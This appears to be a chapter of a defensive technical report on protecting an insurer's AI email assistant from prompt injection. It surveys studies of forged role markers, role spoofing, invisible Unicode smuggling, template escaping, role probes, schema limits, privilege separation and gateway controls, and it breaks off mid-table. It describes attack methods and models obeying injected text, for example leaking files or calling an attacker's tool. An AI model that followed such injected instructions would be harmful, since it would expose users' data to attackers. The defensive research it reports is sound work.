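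### What the reserved token is worth to an attacker

Zhan and colleagues measured how much this encoding matters on four families of open-weight models. They used InjecAgent, a test in which an assistant reads a tool result containing an injected instruction. They drew 400 "direct harm" cases, in which the instruction is to take a harmful action, and 400 "data stealing" cases, in which it is a request for the user's data. They placed a forged system message in the tool result and counted an attack as successful if the model then called the attacker's tool.

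The forged text had identical bytes in three versions of each prompt. In *Reserved*, its markers reached the model as reserved tokens. In *Split*, they arrived as ordinary tokens. Splitting also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might disturb a model regardless of the markers. *Matched* controls for this: it keeps the reserved tokens but breaks up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt is exactly as long as in *Split*. The team defines the identity gap as

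Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

where ASR is the attack success rate. For GLM-4.5 and direct harm, that is 71.1 − 11.1 = 60.0 percentage points. A further version, *Plain words*, replaced the markers with role names in ordinary English.

| Model | Attack | Plain words | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
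| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
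| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since *Matched* stayed within 1.7 points of *Reserved* everywhere. On three of the four families, the encoding alone reduced attack success by 39 to 66 points. On Llama-3.1, the forged message with split markers did worse than plain words. The team ran each test three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. Seven of the eight gaps passed, all except data stealing on Qwen3-8B.

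Qwen3-8B behaves differently because it accepts a forged message as real based on the spelling of the markers. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on this model and changed it by less than 10 points on the others. The model seems to make this mistake in the reasoning it writes before it acts, and that reasoning helped the imitation succeed. With reasoning switched off, the success rate for *Split* in the direct-harm cases fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the versions with reserved tokens did slightly better, and the gap grew to 49.8 points.

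An earlier study by Deng and colleagues found no effect of splitting on Qwen3-8B. It measured the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool, which fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues got nearly the same result when they applied that measure to their own data, even though Deng's way of splitting markers reduced the rate of completed attacks by 54 percentage points. The probability was too close to its maximum to reflect that drop. A provider that tests its own encoding should therefore count completed attacks.

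The effect comes from the embedding, the list of numbers at the marker's position. When only this embedding was replaced on Llama-3.1 and the token sequence stayed the same, success fell from 98.2% to 58.4% with the average of the embeddings of the marker's ordinary pieces, but only to 96.1% with the embedding of an unrelated reserved token. In three pairs of models before and after instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the tuned model always had the stronger preference for the reserved marker. This is probably because reserved markers appear in this training only at genuine message boundaries, so the model learns that new instructions follow them, which also makes a forged boundary more useful to an attacker.

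The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, where an attack counts only if the harm is complete by the end of a multi-step task. Across 409 pairs of user tasks and attacks, splitting the markers lowered attack success by 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. In the banking tasks, it cut attack success on Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%.

### Markers for tools

Many templates also have markers for the start and end of a tool call or result. Hugging Face's setting splits only tokens that a model's configuration declares "special", and many configurations don't declare the tool markers as special. The setting then leaves those markers whole and gives no warning.

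Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers loaded without custom code. These models use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of the configurations, used by 255 of the models, the setting missed 1 to 19 tool or reasoning markers that an attacker could insert. Llama-3.1, Llama-3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models had no such gap. The team tried forged tool markers on four models, where reserved tokens gave the attacker an advantage of 9.4 to 19.9 points. The success rates for forged tool markers were 18 to 51 points lower than for a forged system message. Forged tool markers would still matter to the insurer, whose assistant treats what the claims database returns as trusted, if they could make part of a stranger's e-mail look like a database record.

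The service should encode untrusted text with a copy of the tokenizer that lacks the step for recognising reserved markers but is otherwise unchanged. Calling the tokenizer's inner splitting routine directly instead drops leading spaces and some accents, and returns nothing for an emoji. An engineer could miss these errors because the routine works on the plain characters of a marker, which are probably what they would test. A few models, such as Kimi-K2, keep tool markers in their base vocabulary and need an encoder that explicitly excludes them.

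The protection has very little effect on normal use when implemented properly. It changed no tokens in 562 harmless tool results, because text without markers encodes exactly as before. On 57 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the protected model's completion rate was 69.0% and the unprotected model's was 64.9%. That difference could be due to chance, and the test was too small to reliably detect a loss of less than about 14 percentage points.

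### Imitation markers

Correct encoding stops an attacker from using the real markers, but not from writing something similar. Zhan and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries 115 to 133 other spellings of the markers per model, none containing a reserved token, and keeps the most successful one. In the direct-harm cases, correct encoding lowered the attacker's best success rate by 11 to 52 points when the attacker had only six simple respellings fixed in advance, but by only 2 to 12 points when the attacker used the best spelling from the search. On three of the four models, that spelling used ordinary tokens whose embeddings lie close to those of the reserved ones.

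*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in current commercial models. In role spoofing, outside content poses as a message from the user. The paper's attacker combines imitation markers in ordinary text with wording that a user might write.

A model may refuse a harmful request whoever makes it, so a refusal alone doesn't show whether the model can tell the user from an attacker. The team therefore ran the attacker's task in two ways, first as a request from the user (the control) and then as text in a tool result (the injection). The injection-to-control ratio is the injection success rate divided by the control success rate. At 100%, the model carries out the task as often when it appears in a tool result as when the user asks for it. The table gives the results for AgentDojo's workspace tasks, with over a hundred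 random pairs of user task and attack for each model.

| Model | Ratio | User asks (control) | Tool result asks (injection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 28.6% | 29.7% |

The figure above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error.

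These ratios assume that the attacker's text reaches the model exactly as written. AgentDojo normally puts tool results into YAML, a data format that escapes some characters. The team repeated the test with escaping for two models. GPT-5.4 still had a ratio of 86.6% with YAML and 82.6% with JSON, another common format. Claude Opus 5 resisted the attack with YAML, but its ratio was 83.6% with JSON. The insurer could therefore reduce the risk by choosing a different format for its tool results, but it would have to test which format works for its model and repeat the test after each upgrade.

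The team also tested the attack in a setting of its own, with 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, a calendar, e-mail and heating controls. The user's task and the attacker's came from the same pool, so the model could not detect the attack merely by noticing an unusual request. The attack succeeded in at least 98.5% of cases against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded in 72.5% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model's ratio on AgentDojo suggests that its resistance does not carry over to other settings.

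### Why models confuse roles

A model could in principle find the true role of any text by looking back to the last reserved marker. Edelman and colleagues prove that even a two-layer network can do this. But in ordinary training data, user messages also sound like a user, so a model that infers roles from style is right just as often, and training does not push it to rely on the markers instead.

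Ye and colleagues named the resulting error role confusion. They relabelled user messages as tool output and examined them with the same kind of role classifier they had applied to the gardening conversation. Across four open-weight models, the classifiers still rated this text as 76% to 88% user. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak a file. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command registered least strongly as user text inside the model, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

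To separate the effects of wording and markers, Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a short snippet had come from a tool. One version tested misleading wording alone, by pasting several real messages into a single message. The other tested imitation markers alone, by adding them to messages filled with random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by wording but failed on imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes over wording. The results depend somewhat on how the question is phrased, so they are a poor basis for ranking models.

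Training against one kind of deception did little to protect the model from the other. Qwen3.5-27B failed every deceptive version of this test before it was retrained. After training on misleading wording, it correctly answered all new examples of that kind, but only 36.2% of those with unfamiliar imitation markers and none of those that imitated Qwen's own markers. After training on imitation markers, it correctly answered all the marker examples and none of the wording examples. A provider that has trained its model to keep instructions and data apart may therefore report excellent resistance to injection even though imitation markers still work.

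### Probes that detect forged roles

The serving software applies the template, so it always has the true role of each message. If it could also read the role the model inferred, it could flag any mismatch. The simplest way to get the inferred role is to ask the model. Edelman and colleagues found that this exposed every attack in a set of 1,000 conversations on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. But it takes extra computation, and detection dropped to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen when the attacker added a sentence telling the model how to answer.

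The team's preferred detector is a linear probe, a role classifier like those of Ye and colleagues, which estimates at each token whether the model is treating it as tool output. The probe was trained on made-up conversations of random tokens, with no attacks, so it cannot learn what a user typically sounds like and has to rely on how the model represents roles. It judges a tool result by the highest score of any token, so an attacker can't hide a forged message by surrounding it with harmless text.

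The probes detected every attack in the same 1,000 conversations, including those with the added sentence, and produced no false positives on 1,000 clean ones. On a larger and more varied test, they caught over 99% of attacks at a threshold that produced no false positives. They also did better than classifiers trained directly on examples of injection.

Zero false alarms in 1,000 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an insurer whose assistant handled 10,000 tool results a day would get 40 false alarms a day. The team also set the threshold on test data, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is. Some harmless documents might be harder to classify than those in the test. For example, if a policyholder pasted in a conversation with the insurer's own chatbot, the probe might detect user text inside a tool result and raise a false alarm.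 The evaluation left out attacks that failed against the model in all eight attempts, which is reasonable for a second line of defence. It also did not include an attacker who optimises the text to evade the probe. By design, the probe misses any injection that does not imitate another role.

Results for similar probes are much weaker. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work for the security vendor Operant AI, compared five detectors that read a model's internal state, including one adapted from the role classifiers of Ye and colleagues. They used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts with the same layout, and scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, where 50% is guessing. The adapted role classifier scored 71% on a Qwen model and 77% on a Gemma model. For attacks that had worked, it scored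 82% and 80%. These results don't contradict those for the newer probe, because the study did not test that probe and many of its attacks do not imitate a role. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a provider should publish figures for the exact probe it runs.

These detectors all need the model's activations, so only the provider can run them. Providers have already started doing so. Edelman and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of linear probes that flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

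### What to document and what to let customers test

If the interface accepts only text, the insurer cannot see whether the service encodes markers correctly. Researchers have the same problem. On Qwen3-8B, Zhan and colleagues measured success rates of 84.8% with forged markers and 20.4% without. Chang and colleagues had measured 65.9% and 10.7% on the same model and benchmark through a hosted service. Nobody outside that service can tell how much of the difference comes from the encoding.

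A provider should state, for each model and each message field, whether it rejects marker text, alters it or encodes it as ordinary tokens. It should cover markers for roles, tools and reasoning, and disclose whether any older interface still accepts an already formatted prompt string containing markers. Publishing these details doesn't help an attacker much, since correct encoding does not depend on secrecy.

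Customers also need a way to check the statement. A provider could offer a test call that returns the token IDs for a request or, if it wants to keep its vocabulary private, just the count of reserved tokens in each field. That count should always be zero for the field that holds the e-mail. Until such a call exists, customers can use the token count on the bill as a rough check for models whose markers are public. Qwen3's twelve-character marker should add about six tokens to a message when encoded as ordinary text. If it adds only one, the service has probably encoded it as a reserved token. The extra tokens count towards the customer's quota, but only when marker text is present. The provider should log token IDs too, because the text looks the same whether the marker was encoded as a reserved token or as ordinary text.

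Measuring the identity gap requires control over the tokenizer, so the provider has to measure it and publish the result. The insurer can measure the injection-to-control ratio through the normal interface. It should use its own tools and output format, because the choice between YAML and JSON mattered a lot for Claude Opus 5. If the provider runs a role probe, it should return the result with the model's response, so that the insurer's code can hold back an outgoing reply until a clerk has read the e-mail.

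## Enforcing the format of inputs

A format check is ordinary code that compares a request with fixed rules, such as which roles may appear or how many digits a claim number has. It doesn't interpret meaning, so it gives the same answer every time and is easy to test. But the hidden passage in the e-mail about the dented door is plain English in a field that accepts plain English, so it passes every check on messages, files and characters. Those checks block other attacks, such as a forged conversation history or text that the clerk can't see. To limit the hidden passage's effect, the insurer has to apply format rules to what one model may pass to another.

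### Messages, roles and files

Each check on the structure of a request also rejects some requests that a customer has good reason to send.

| Check | What it stops | Legitimate input it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Only listed roles, in a permitted order | invented roles; a tool result that answers no tool call | several user messages in a row |
| Only the customer's server writes system and developer messages | end users who give their own text higher authority | applications that let users set standing instructions |
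| Past assistant and tool turns must match a record | forged history | sample dialogues, shortened histories, conversations moved from another service |
| Every field has a declared type | lists or extra fields where the code expects text | requests from outdated client software |
| Maximum length | floods of text that crowd out instructions or run up the bill | long e-mail threads |
| File type, judged by content and not by name | programs disguised as photos | unusual photo formats, password-protected documents |

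The check on past turns matters because the model accepts whatever history the application sends. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined 17 plugins that website owners install to add a chatbot to their pages. In eight of them, used by about 8,000 websites, the visitor's browser sent the whole conversation with each new message, and the plugin never checked that the earlier messages were genuine. A visitor could therefore invent past turns, and seven of the eight plugins accepted invented system messages as well as assistant ones. None of the eight showed the website's owner any sign of such attempts. According to *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), which cites this study, forged histories made injection three to eight times as successful.

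The provider behind such a plugin receives a correctly formatted request with a valid key, so the customer has to fix the problem. The insurer's server should keep the history itself, accept only the clerk's new text from the browser, and assign the role in its own code.

A provider could also attach a message authentication code to every reply, a short string computed from the reply and a secret key. When the customer sends the reply back as history, the provider recomputes the code and rejects the turn if it doesn't match. This would also expose changes made by someone who had broken into the insurer's database. The code has to cover the conversation and the position of the turn, or an attacker could move a genuine reply into another conversation. For tool results from the customer's own code, the provider can only check that each one answers a call the model made. Customers who write sample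 replies or summarise old turns would need a way to mark that text as their own.

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for validating all inputs, including images and audio. If a policyholder attaches a repair estimate as a PDF, the insurer should extract the text and apply its text rules to it. A photo of the door is harder to validate, because the model may read words directly from the image, where character checks don't apply.

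### Unicode normalisation and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often allows several ways to write what looks like the same text. A filter that searches for one of them misses the others, so programs normalise text by converting it to one agreed form. The specification *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026) defines four such forms, two of which matter here. NFC merges only variants that should always look the same, such as a "Ç" stored as one character or as a C and a cedilla. NFKC also merges variants that can look different, such as full-width letters, superscripts and fractions.

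The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as user names. Whistler warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". In a repair estimate, for example, it changes "2½ hours" to "21⁄2 hours" and "3 m²" of paint to "3 m2". The insurer can avoid this by giving the model the NFC version and using the NFKC version only for scanning. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends also inspecting the original and raising an alert if normalisation removed control or formatting characters.

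A service should normalise text before it deletes reserved markers or applies length limits. NFKC turns full-width punctuation into ordinary punctuation, so normalising after the deletion could create a new marker. NFKC can also expand text up to 18 times, according to the Unicode Consortium, so 10,000 characters that pass a limit could become 180,000.

NFKC does not convert look-alike letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word. The evidence comes from research on detecting AI-written text, where people use such letters to evade detection. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that NFKC had no effect on the attack and added a table of replacements. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared a short table of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list of confusable characters. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters and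 the short table 61.8%, but the full list increased false alarms on human writing for four of nine detectors, while the short table caused none. Either could corrupt ordinary words written by an insurer's Russian-speaking policyholders, so the insurer could limit replacements to words that mix alphabets.

Some characters are invisible, so a sender can use them to give the model text that a human reader cannot see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) put invisible instructions into trivia questions and collected 8,308 answers from five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the hidden instruction in 16.9% of cases without tools and in 71.2% with a tool for running code. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 0.1% and 20.6%.

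These rates overstate the danger from a stranger's e-mail, because in three of the four types of prompt, the system prompt told the model about the hidden text, and an e-mail's sender can't write the insurer's system prompt. When the system prompt gave no hint, the models complied in at most 1.1% of cases without the tool and 11% with it. Graves did not test hints in the document itself, which a sender could write, and the models are no longer current. But removing hidden text takes little effort, and 11% would be a high rate for an assistant that can run code.

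A filter has to remove invisible characters by their code numbers, since normalisation is not enough. The security blog trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that NFKC normalisation does not remove "tag" characters, one of the two kinds that Graves tested. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes another problem in Java, which stores each tag character in two halves. Deleting a tag character can bring two stray halves together to form another, so the filter must also delete stray halves and repeat until nothing changes. The main drawback of removing tag characters is that the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which rely on them, turn into plain black flags.

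Zero-width characters need more care because some Indic scripts and many emoji depend on them. Graves therefore advises filtering specific suspicious patterns. The sanitiser in *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a study of hidden messages in model output, instead deletes every format-control character after NFC normalisation. An insurer that did this to incoming mail could damage a policyholder's message in Hindi.

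None of these filters can read text that someone has encoded in ordinary characters. The input scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of payments made by AI agents, caught zero-width characters, full-width letters and look-alike characters but missed instructions encoded in base-64. A service must decode such text before scanning it, but decoding everything that might be base-64 would also produce a lot of gibberish.

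### Escaping in prompt templates

Many applications build a prompt from a template with slots for text that changes. Handlebars, a popular template engine designed for web pages, has a raw slot that inserts text unchanged and a default slot that escapes it for HTML. Escaping replaces characters that a browser might treat as code, such as angle brackets, with harmless equivalents. An insurer might reasonably assume that the default slot also protects a prompt.

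*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tested that assumption. The study used 16 scenarios, including e-mail triage and customer support, with an untrusted document in one slot. The document contained an instruction either to abandon the task or to reveal a secret, with no role markers or with forged ones from one of six families. Four models each received every combination three times with escaping and three times without. Including harmless controls, the study ran 5,760 trials and cost $1.63.

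The table shows how many of each family's markers survived escaping unchanged, and the attack success rates for the model and goal with the clearest effect in each case.

| Marker family | Markers that survive | GPT-4o mini abandons task: raw | Escaped | GPT-3.5 Turbo reveals secret: raw | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | – | 88% | 90% | 35% | 35% |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% | 33% | 33% |
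| Speaker names with colons | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama 2 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% | 29% | 25% |
| ChatML (used by some OpenAI and Qwen models) | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Llama 3 | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% | 50% | 35% |
| XML tags | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% | 35% | 27% |

Escaping helped only where it changed the markers. Square brackets, colons and the hash signs of Markdown headings have no special meaning in HTML, so an HTML escaper does not change them. Escaping protected the other families only because their markers happen to use angle brackets.

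Even altered markers often worked. GPT-4o mini obeyed the escaped XML version in 75% of trials. A browser follows fixed rules and will not treat an escaped bracket as code, but a language model can recognise the escaped form and guess its meaning. The row without markers points to a bigger problem, because a bare instruction contains nothing to escape and still succeeded about nine times in ten.

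Across all families, escaping lowered the rate of abandoned tasks from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini and from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack in both modes, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of slot. The differences between families are rough, because each rate comes from only 16 scenarios and the repeat runs used identical prompts. The drop for XML tags amounts to about three scenarios. All four models are old. They received the markers as ordinary text, and Rashidi expects a larger effect on services that turn typed markers into reserved tokens.

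Rashidi recommends leaving escaping on and says it has no drawbacks, which is a slight overstatement. Handlebars replaces the apostrophe in the name O'Brien with a code, and if the assistant copies that code into a database query, the query may not find the policyholder.

### Constraining what a model can write

Format checks also work on a model's output. A schema is a formal description of permitted output, for instance an eight-digit number followed by one of five words. In schema-constrained generation, the serving software enforces the schema while the model writes. Before each token, it works out the set *A* of tokens that could continue the output so far towards something valid. If the model gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*), the software replaces it with

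p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u) if *v* is in *A*, and p′(v) = 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all tokens *u* in *A*. Suppose the model has written seven digits of a claim number and now gives "4" a probability of 0.30, "7" a probability of 0.10 and the word "and" the remaining 0.60. The schema requires a digit, so "and" drops to zero. The permitted tokens add up to 0.40, which raises "4" to 0.75 and "7" to 0.25.

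If the model finishes its output, the result always fits the schema, but the software can force an answer that the model considered unlikely. If the e-mail contains no claim number, the model may put nearly all its probability on a response that reports this, but the schema allows only digits, so the model outputs a made-up number. The insurer should therefore include an explicit "none found" value in the schema.

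Only the provider can change these probabilities, but a customer can check the finished output. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety filters, describes the usual loop, in which a program tests the output against the schema, calls the model again if the output fails, and returns a default answer after a set number of failed attempts. This takes more calls but works with any model.

Describing the permitted values in the prompt is much weaker than either method. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), an assistant had instructions to refuse any web address not on a list, but this defence worked only some of the time against indirect injection.

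### Restricting what one model can pass to another

A schema for one model's output also controls the input of any model that receives that output. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides an assistant into two parts. A quarantined model reads outside content but cannot act. It can pass only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to a privileged model, which can act but never sees the outside content.

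Three assistants use this design. In the shopping assistant, the quarantined model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supports the product. The privileged model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. The calendar assistant receives proposed meeting times from a list of fixed slots. The bug-fixing assistant receives line numbers, a type of bug and the file's position in a numbered list, so that not even the file name passes as text.

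| Assistant | Tasks completed: undefended | Defended | Attack success: undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Jacob and colleagues used one fixed attack text for each assistant, so the absence of successful attacks is weak evidence on its own. The stronger argument for enforcing the format is that instructions in free text cannot reach the model that acts. How much less useful the assistant becomes depends on how much of the task fits into numbers and lists. Meeting times fit, but a bug report explains its problem in words, and the assistant fixed about a third fewer bugs without that explanation.

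The insurer could have one model read the e-mail about the dented door and pass on an eight-digit claim number and one of five categories (new claim, question, change of details, complaint or other). A second model would look up the claim and write the reply. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the upper limit on the information that can cross such a boundary as the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed values.

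| What the first model may pass on | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One of five categories | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Eight-digit claim number | 100 million | 26.6 bits |
| Both | 500 million | 28.9 bits |
| 500 characters of free text | about 10⁹⁸⁹ | about 3,285 bits |

The last row assumes the 95 printable characters of basic English text. A free-text field of that length can hold about 114 times as much information as the number and category together, which is easily enough for the instruction to fetch a stranger's file and mail it out.

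A field that carries few bits can still be unsafe. Four characters of free text carry fewer bits than the number and category, but they can spell "send". The insurer can check that none of the five categories is an instruction, which it could never do for 10⁹⁸⁹ possible texts. A number with no limit on its digits can also encode a whole message. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this kind of encoding, and the insurer should limit the length of its numbers for the same reason.

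A value can fit the required format and still be false. The hidden passage might cause the first model to return another policyholder's claim number. That number has eight digits and belongs to a real claim, so it satisfies the schema, and the second model opens the wrong file. The sender can also do this without an injection, by giving the other number in the e-mail as their own. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their guarantee. A check digit would catch most typing errors, but not a genuine claim number that belongs to someone else.

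The insurer could narrow the schema by having its code look up the sender's address, find the three claims that belong to it and let the first model choose only 1, 2, 3 or "none". No permitted value would then refer to anyone else's claim. But this relies on identifying the sender correctly, and it fails when a policyholder's spouse or garage writes from a different address. If the insurer keeps the eight-digit field for such cases, its code has to check who may see the claim before running the lookup.

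A false category is dangerous only if the category authorizes something. An attacker can make the first model choose any of the five categories, but filing a complaint as a question mostly wastes a clerk's time. Adding a sixth category called "approved for payment" would let any sender approve payments.

The second model also can't answer the policyholder's questions, because it never sees them. If the policyholder asks whether the insurance covers a rental car, the model receives only the category "question". The privileged model can place the original text somewhere without reading it, as the calendar assistant does with meeting descriptions, so the insurer could show the clerk the e-mail next to a draft reply. The insurer should not store the text in claim notes that the second model reads later, because the model would then read the hidden passage from the database.

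### What services check and what they leave to customers

A service has to parse a request before running it, so the interface is the natural place to reject unknown roles and wrong field types. According to Jacob and colleagues, most providers also offer constrained generation, under the name "structured outputs". Providers do much less about the characters inside a text field. AWS tells builders of AI agents to sanitise and normalise inputs in their own application code before sending them to a model, and to use Bedrock's Guardrails as another layer.

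AWS supplies sample code that customers can run themselves to handle invisible tag characters. Alternatively, customers can define two "denied topics" in Guardrails, each with a description and examples. Denied topics can detect or block a message but can't remove the characters from it, so a policyholder whose signature includes the Welsh flag emoji, which contains tag characters, might get no answer. They are also an odd choice for this task because they classify text by subject, while a short program can find the characters exactly by their code numbers.

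A provider has good reason not to normalise everything centrally, since it doesn't know whether a field holds a repair estimate, a formula or a message in Hindi. But it could safely apply NFC by default, since most text is already in that form. It could also remove tag characters outside valid flags and report how many it removed. NFKC and replacing look-alike characters should be options for each field, preferably applied to a copy that only the detector reads.

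The customer has to supply every rule that depends on its business, because no provider can know that claim numbers have eight digits, which five categories the insurer uses, or which claims belong to the person who sent the e-mail.

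## Screening requests and responses at the gateway

A well-formed request can still come from someone who has stolen the insurer's API key, and the e-mail inside it can contain the hidden passage in plain English. The gateway deals with both problems, using ordinary code to identify the caller and enforce limits, and detectors to check the text.

A request may pass through two gateways. The provider runs one in front of its models, and a large customer may run another in front of all the providers it uses. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe a customer's gateway at PayPal, where they work. It runs on Envoy, an open-source program that relays network traffic, and gives PayPal's staff and applications access to more than 100 models.

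### The path through the gateway

PayPal's gateway first checks the caller's credential. Applications hold only an internal credential, which a provider's own interface would reject. The gateway obtains the provider's key itself and never gives it to applications. If the insurer worked this way, a credential leaked from an application's settings could not be used to reach the provider directly, and the insurer could revoke it without disturbing other applications. Until it was revoked, a thief could still use it at the gateway. As Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge, the gateway also becomes a more valuable target because it can obtain the keys for every provider.

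Next, the gateway reads the name of the requested model and checks the policy to see whether this caller may use it. It returns the same "not found" error for a forbidden model as for one that does not exist, so callers can't use the errors to discover restricted models.

Then the gateway checks quotas. It can limit requests per minute, and it also converts tokens to money and compares the caller's spending with a budget:

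ρ = (1/θ) Σ c(*m*)

Here c(*m*) is what the caller has spent on model *m* in the current day, week or month, the sum runs over the models the budget covers, and θ is the limit. The gateway blocks further requests for those models once ρ reaches 1. A clerk with a monthly limit of $200 who has spent $150 on one model and $40 on another has ρ = 0.95. PayPal typically sends a warning at 0.9.

A quota only roughly caps what a thief can spend, because the gateway adds the cost of a request to the counter after the response ends. If a thief started 500 requests at once, each costing 50 cents, all of them could pass the check before the gateway had counted any, and the spending could exceed the limit by almost $250. A limit on requests per minute makes this harder.

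Costs can also rise without a theft. Zhou and colleagues list inflated costs among the aims of attackers who plant text in outside content. For example, an e-mail could make the assistant run a long series of tool calls with the insurer's genuine key. The quota may be the only gateway check triggered. PayPal's budgets apply to people, so an assistant that answers mail unattended would need its own limit. A quota does not protect the other policyholder's claim file, because stealing it takes only two tool calls.

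After these checks, the input detectors screen the text before it reaches the model, and the output detectors screen the response. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that Bedrock runs all the configured filters on the input in parallel. If one of them blocks the input, the caller gets a prepared message and AWS charges only for the screening. If a filter blocks the response, the customer pays for both the screening and the blocked response. In the insurer's case, every tool result comes back in a new request, so each step of a task adds another chance of a false alarm.

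PayPal's detectors scan for personal and payment data, and run only in applications that need this protection. Sasidharan and colleagues describe no detector for prompt injection and list further safety controls as future work. Their system is therefore good evidence about access control, but not about detecting attacks.

The access checks add very little delay. In a benchmark with 2,257 requests per second on two small servers, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took at most 11 milliseconds longer. No request failed, and halving the load changed none of these figures. PayPal's busiest single workload peaks at 1,000 requests per second, less than half the test's rate. The company reports processing about 200 billion tokens a day in production, with 99.999% availability.

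The benchmark left out the data-protection detectors and all processing of the response text. All simulated users also shared one credential, so the gateway could authenticate them from memory. An insurer that adds a detector has to measure the extra delay itself.

### What happens when a detector finds something

| Outcome | What the model receives | Who learns of the finding | Effect of a false alarm |
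|---|---|---|---|
| Block | nothing | the application, usually also a log | a policyholder gets no answer |
| Mask | the text with the flagged part replaced | depends on the service | the model may lack a detail it needs |
| Annotate | the full text | the application | whatever the application's code does |
| Record only | the full text | whoever reads the log | a useless log entry |

Masking suits personal data because the detector identifies which characters to replace, but it can interfere with the model's task. Sasidharan and colleagues give the example of a model that has to apply an age-based rule but receives a masked date. Their gateway can instead insert a realistic substitute and restore the original in the response. If the insurer did this with claim numbers, the gateway would also have to restore the number in the model's tool calls, or the lookup would fail.

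A service can treat injected instructions similarly if it can locate them. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a defence that uses a language model to find and remove the injected text, so that the assistant can finish the user's task. This would be the ideal outcome for the e-mail about the dented door, since the policyholder would still get an answer.

Annotation is useful when the service detects an attack but does not filter it. Microsoft returns two values with each response, one for whether Prompt Shields detected an attack and one for whether the service filtered it. If only the first is true, the insurer's code could hold the reply for a clerk, as it could after an alert from a role probe, but somebody has to write the code that reads these values.

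Recording is the least disruptive choice, and Google recommends it as a starting point. Model Armor, Google's screening service, has an "inspect only" mode that writes findings to the customer's log. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, this mode is not useful unless the customer has enabled logging. The mode is also the default when a customer turns on screening for a whole project, so an insurer that turns it on and changes nothing else will block no attacks.

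### Bedrock Guardrails, Prompt Shields and Model Armor

| | Bedrock Guardrails | Prompt Shields | Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
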